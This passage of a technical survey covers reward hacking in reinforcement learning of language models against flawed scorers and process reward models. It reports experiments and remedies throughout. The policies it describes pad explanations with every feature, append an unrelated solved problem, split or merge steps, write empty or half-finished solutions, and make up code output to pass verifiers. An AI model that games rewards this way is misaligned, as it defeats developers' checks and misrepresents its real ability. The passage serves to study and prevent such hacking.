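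Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of faulty scorer:

- The outcome-only scorer checks only that the explanation names the right decision.
- The sufficiency scorer rewards citing enough features to fix the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones.
- The recall-only scorer rewards covering a minimal reason, also with no penalty for irrelevant features.
- The noisy scorer randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
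- The coarse scorer cannot tell apart features of the same group.
- The outdated scorer uses a version of the gate with one rule missing.
- The language-model judge reads the explanation to decide which features it cites, a task that a fixed program does for the other scorers.

The audit tested each scorer on prepared explanations whose true scores were known. Some were faithful, and others were incomplete, padded with every feature, or wrong. Selection error is the share of pairs of unequal quality in which the scorer prefers the worse explanation, with ties counted as half. The signed gap is the scorer's average rating minus the average true score, so it is positive for an optimistic scorer and negative for a pessimistic one.

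The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and each run had 150 training steps. Before training, its true score was 0.731 on 96 decisions from gates excluded from training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Scorer used for training | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with a training signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
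| Exact | 0 | 0 | 93%, 84% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.641 |
| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |
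| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 |

### Four outcomes of training

The runs ended in four ways. When trained against the sufficiency and recall-only scorers, the policy hacked the reward by citing more and more features. In the first sufficiency run, the scorer rated the final explanations at 0.940 on average, but their true score had fallen to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a developer who monitored only word counts would have missed the padding.

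The outcome-only scorer gave the policy little training signal. Nearly every explanation named the right decision, so on 137 of the 150 steps all eight in a group received the same reward and every advantage was zero. The true score drifted slightly downwards.

Noise diluted the signal. A 5% error rate did little harm, but at 15% and 30% the policy finished worse than it started. With ten features, even a 15% error rate corrupts about 80% of explanations. This damage was easier to notice because the scorer's own ratings fell faster than the true score.

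The remaining scorers did little or no harm because they ranked explanations nearly correctly. By the end of one run, the outdated scorer rated the explanations 0.375 too low on average, yet the policy reached 0.840. GRPO-style training subtracts the group's average reward, so an error that lowers every score equally has no effect.

### How well the audit predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final score of the two runs with the exact reward (0.871) minus the final score of the run in question. They fitted the formula

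$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps with a signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual damage of 0.204. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.071, less than half of the actual 0.158.

Optimistic scorers have the larger constant only when the fit includes the factor u. Refitting the published points on selection error alone gives constants of about 0.60 for optimistic scorers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. The sufficiency scorer and the 15% noisy scorer had similar selection errors and did similar damage, 0.218 and 0.208 on average, but the sufficiency scorer did it in only about 60% as many effective steps. So in these runs optimism did more harm per effective step, but not clearly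 more per run.

The formula was also fitted after the runs it describes. The replication is a better test. It used new software and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency scorer did damage in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

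In other ways, the replication supports the concern about optimism more directly. With matched settings, the sufficiency scorer lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, and 15% noise lowered it by 0.018 and 0.012. The recall-only scorer lowered it by 0.122. The refitted constants were 0.565 and 0.175, a ratio of 3.2, but the ratio's 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5. A developer can therefore use selection error and the signed gap to compare scorers, but not to predict how many points a run will lose.

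Whether a judge scores too high or too low also depends on the texts in the audit. The language-model judge scored the prepared explanations slightly too low, but at the start of training it gave the policy's own explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. It still ranked explanations well enough that these inflated scores did no measurable harm in the one run that used the judge. An audit should still include the policy's own output.

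The padding also carried over to new tasks. On five real access policies that the models had not seen, the hacked model cited nearly every feature and got the highest overall score of any model compared, 0.779. The padding showed up in its precision, which was among the lowest, but not in its overall score.

These findings come from models of about 4 billion parameters and essentially one family of tasks. Training on real access policies did no measurable damage, but that task was too easy to provide much training signal. Several of the original results also rest on a single run. The results depend on the training algorithm as well. With a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates, the 15% noise run collapsed to 0.083, and even one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401.

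### ScalePRM's training runs

Written reasoning has no exact score to compare with a PRM's, but on mathematics problems with known answers a developer can check whether accuracy rises. *ScalePRM* trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem, using its PRMs as the reward. Those PRMs had been trained on majority-vote labels. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

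| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 34.5% |
| Known answers | 43.9% |
| PRM that gives verdicts only | 44.1% |
| PRM that writes explanations first | 47.4% |

Surprisingly, training against a learned scorer worked better than training against the known answers. The lead also appears when results are averaged over sixteen attempts per problem, so it is not just luck on one attempt. But the PRM had learned from the verdicts of a model much larger than the policy, so the policy may have benefited indirectly from that model's judgment, which the known answers did not provide.

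In these runs, the PRM judged every step and then the whole solution, but only the final verdict set the reward, so every step in a solution received the same reward. The developers also tried using the step verdicts directly on three of the benchmarks. The best method, Selective Advantage, drops the training signal for correct steps in failed solutions and for wrong steps in successful ones. It reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. However, using step scores also gave the policy new ways to cheat.

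*ScalePRM* describes three exploits:

1. **Appending a solved problem.** The policy attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the second problem and gave full marks, while accuracy fell to nearly zero. The fix is a format check that requires exactly one answer and allows no text after it.
2. **Splitting steps.** When 40% of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy broke simple arithmetic into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39. A wrong step costs 0.08 of the reward in a five-step solution, but only 0.02 in a twenty-step one. Selective Advantage led to the same behaviour when it had no step penalty.
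3. **Merging steps.** Another method divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the policy put its whole solution into one step and collected the full amount. This too happened without a step penalty.

The developers also tried a reward without a PRM. The policy wrote sixteen solutions, and each one earned a reward if its answer matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as rewarding agreement with the known answers. After 150 training steps it collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A majority vote can produce useful labels for existing solutions, but using it as a reward reinforces consistent answers even when they are wrong.

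### uPRM and its supervised twin

Gadetsky and colleagues compared uPRM as a training reward with a supervised PRM that had the same design and learned from the same solutions, but with PRM800K's human labels. The runs with each PRM used a training method called PURE.

PURE uses approximately the lowest step score instead of the sum, a method called min-form credit assignment. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow, so a policy can gain by adding easy steps. The earlier five-step solution had scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90. Ten more steps scored at 0.95 would raise the sum from 4.30 to 13.80, but the lowest score would stay at 0.60 however many good steps the policy added.

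The next table gives the average accuracy on three test sets. Where training collapsed, the figure comes from the last saved model before the collapse.

| Policy | Known answers | uPRM | Supervised twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3%, no collapse | 45.8%, then collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3%, no collapse | Collapse within 50 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6%, then collapse | Collapse after about 30 steps |

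The two PRMs also failed in different ways. Trained against the supervised twin, the policy learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, which that PRM scored at about 0.65. Trained against uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. uPRM scored this response 0.99.

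That score is correct if the PRM is meant to judge validity, because the solution's only step is correct and the solution's score is its lowest step score. Better step labels would not help, so the remedy is to check that the solution is complete.

To find the cause of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised learning, using uPRM's labels instead of the human ones. A policy trained against it put its entire solution into a single step rather than writing empty responses. Which exploit appears therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. The experiment used only one set of human labels and one family of policies, so it does not show that human labels are generally easier to hack.

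### Remedies that need known answers

PURE recommends adding a reward for correct final answers on 10% of the problems. In tests by Gadetsky and colleagues, this did not reliably prevent hacking, and with the smallest policy and the supervised twin, the collapse came sooner.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give known answers more authority. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. If every answer in the group is wrong, GRPO has no signal, and only then does the method use step scores. For step j of solution i, it adds up the PRM's scores from that step to the end:

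$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step k and $S_i$ is the number of steps. The method then normalises these sums within the group, as GRPO does with outcome rewards.

Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had no right answer in its group for 45.6% of the MATH problems. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks after training with different rewards.

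| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Both ways of using the PRM did better than ignoring it when the gate was applied, and worse when it wasn't. The full method gained 3.0 points over GRPO. The paper's headline figure of about 20% averages relative gains, and most of it comes from one small benchmark where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain was 1.6 points. Dr. GRPO, an improved version of GRPO that uses no PRM, averaged 26.6% with the smaller policy, so the gate's advantage over a good baseline is modest.

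Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that the training signal stays the same if all the cumulated rewards $c_{i,j}$ for a problem rise by the same amount. But if the policy learns a style that raises the score of every step, the cumulated rewards rise by different amounts, and longer solutions still benefit. For example, if each step's score rises by 0.1, the cumulated reward at the start of a solution rises by 0.5 for five steps and by 1.5 for fifteen. The gate limits the harm because the policy can exploit this only on problems where all its answers are wrong.

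The remedies differ in whether they need an outcome oracle, meaning a reliable check of the final answer.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Needs an outcome oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | Appended problems, some incomplete solutions | No |
| Step penalty | Splitting and merging steps | No |
| Lowest step score (PURE) | Padding with easy steps | No |
| Penalty for irrelevant reasons | Citing everything | No, but the scorer must be able to judge relevance |
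| Known answers on 10% of problems | Drift away from right answers, unreliably | Yes |
| VeriGate's gate | The PRM overruling a known answer | Yes |

Developers therefore cannot use the last two remedies for an unformalised proof or a research plan. They can mix in problems that have known answers, but success on those does not show that the policy behaves well on the rest.

### How much error a training run can tolerate

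Studies of faulty rewards seem to conflict on how much error is acceptable. Most of them test verifiers of whole answers, but the same question applies to step scores.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for an entire group of programs with probability p. This turns every advantage A into −A, so the average signal is

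$$(1 - p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A$$

At an error rate of p = 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the original signal, in the right direction. Its score stayed within one percentage point of training without errors at every rate up to 20%, was about two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The evaluation had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

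Reversing a whole group is a mild error because the ranking inside every other group remains perfect. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.900 without errors, 0.891 when they reversed 10% of the groups, and 0.864 when they made independent errors on 10% of the programs. When they replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Those were single runs, but they resemble training against a PRM more closely than random reversals do.

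*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied reward errors that follow a pattern. The policies added and subtracted decimal numbers, so a program could always compute the true reward. Random errors only slowed training. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format also only slowed it, because the policy learned to use another format.

Accepting wrong answers in a predictable way was much worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, by about training step 50 nearly all wrong answers passed, and the policy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy began its solutions with that word and also stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

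The initial error rate did not predict these results. Few solutions contained "python" at first, so the verifier made few mistakes until the policy learned to include it. In another experiment, a verifier that accepted answers on only one side of the correct value caused a collapse. A verifier that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about which errors matter most. Arunkumar and colleagues report that in its experiments on grade-school problems, which added random errors of both kinds, false rejections did more harm than false acceptances.

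| Study | Task | Errors | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Short Python programs | Random, equal in both directions | Small losses up to about 30% when whole groups are reversed |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Random, each kind separately | False rejection hurts more |
| Egashira and colleagues | Decimal arithmetic | Random and systematic | Systematic false acceptance hurts most |
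| Arunkumar and colleagues | Explaining access decisions | Random and systematic | Optimistic scorers invite hacking; noise dilutes |

These findings are compatible. The harm from random errors depends partly on how many solutions each kind affects. If a policy already solves 90% of its problems, a 20% false rejection rate mislabels 18 solutions in 100, while a 20% false acceptance rate mislabels two. That may be why false rejection did more harm on easy problems. When errors are systematic, the policy can change how often they occur by learning to avoid patterns that cause false rejections and to repeat those that cause false acceptances.

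A PRM's errors are at least partly systematic, so a finding that training tolerates 20% random error does not mean a PRM with a 20% error rate is safe to use. For the same reason, developers choosing between two scorers that rank solutions about equally well should prefer the pessimistic one.

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which may make weak rewards look better than they are. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen with Llama models and attributes their different responses to training mainly to Qwen's extra mathematical pretraining. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama behaved much more like Qwen. A policy with less background in its subject may need a more accurate scorer.

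If the rewarded steps are a model's private reasoning, training can also make that text less informative to the people overseeing the model.

### Running and stopping a training run

No published procedure guarantees a safe run, but the experiments suggest the following routine:

1. **Audit the scorer.** Form pairs of solutions to the same problem from the gold sample, and measure how often the PRM prefers the worse one. Include solutions with padding, missing conclusions, merged steps and unrelated additions. Record the signed gap as well, both on these solutions and on the policy's current output.
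2. **Run a short pilot.** Measure how many groups contain solutions with different rewards. If most groups have identical rewards, the run will be starved of signal. Read the highest-scoring solutions, since new exploits are likely to appear there first.
3. **Check against gold judgments during the run.** Give experts solutions to the same set of problems at each check, without showing them the PRM's scores. Start early, because the supervised twin collapsed after as few as 30 steps, and one of its runs failed before the first model was saved.
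4. **Watch for warning signs between checks.** These include a sudden change in reward, solution length or number of steps, and a jump in the distance from the starting policy. A second PRM can help too. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on the product of PRM scores averaged 0.51 on the PRM it had trained against and 0.03 on another. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14.
5. **Set a stopping rule in advance.** For example, stop if the PRM's average score rises over two checks while the experts see no improvement, and stop at once if solutions become empty or incomplete. Then return to the last model that passed a gold check.
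6. **Relabel before continuing.** Have experts label new solutions from the policy, including the ones that fooled the PRM. Retrain the PRM on some of them and keep the rest for a fresh audit. Resume from the model saved before the exploit appeared, since a policy that has learned a trick may carry it into other tasks.

Using the same problems at each check makes small declines easier to detect. With 200 different problems each time and a success rate near 60%, a change has to exceed about ten percentage points to stand out from chance. With the same 200 problems, a fall of five points can stand out. If 15 solutions go from right to wrong and 5 go from wrong to right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If experts can grade only 50 solutions per check, they may notice a collapse but miss a slow decline, so the run should be shorter.
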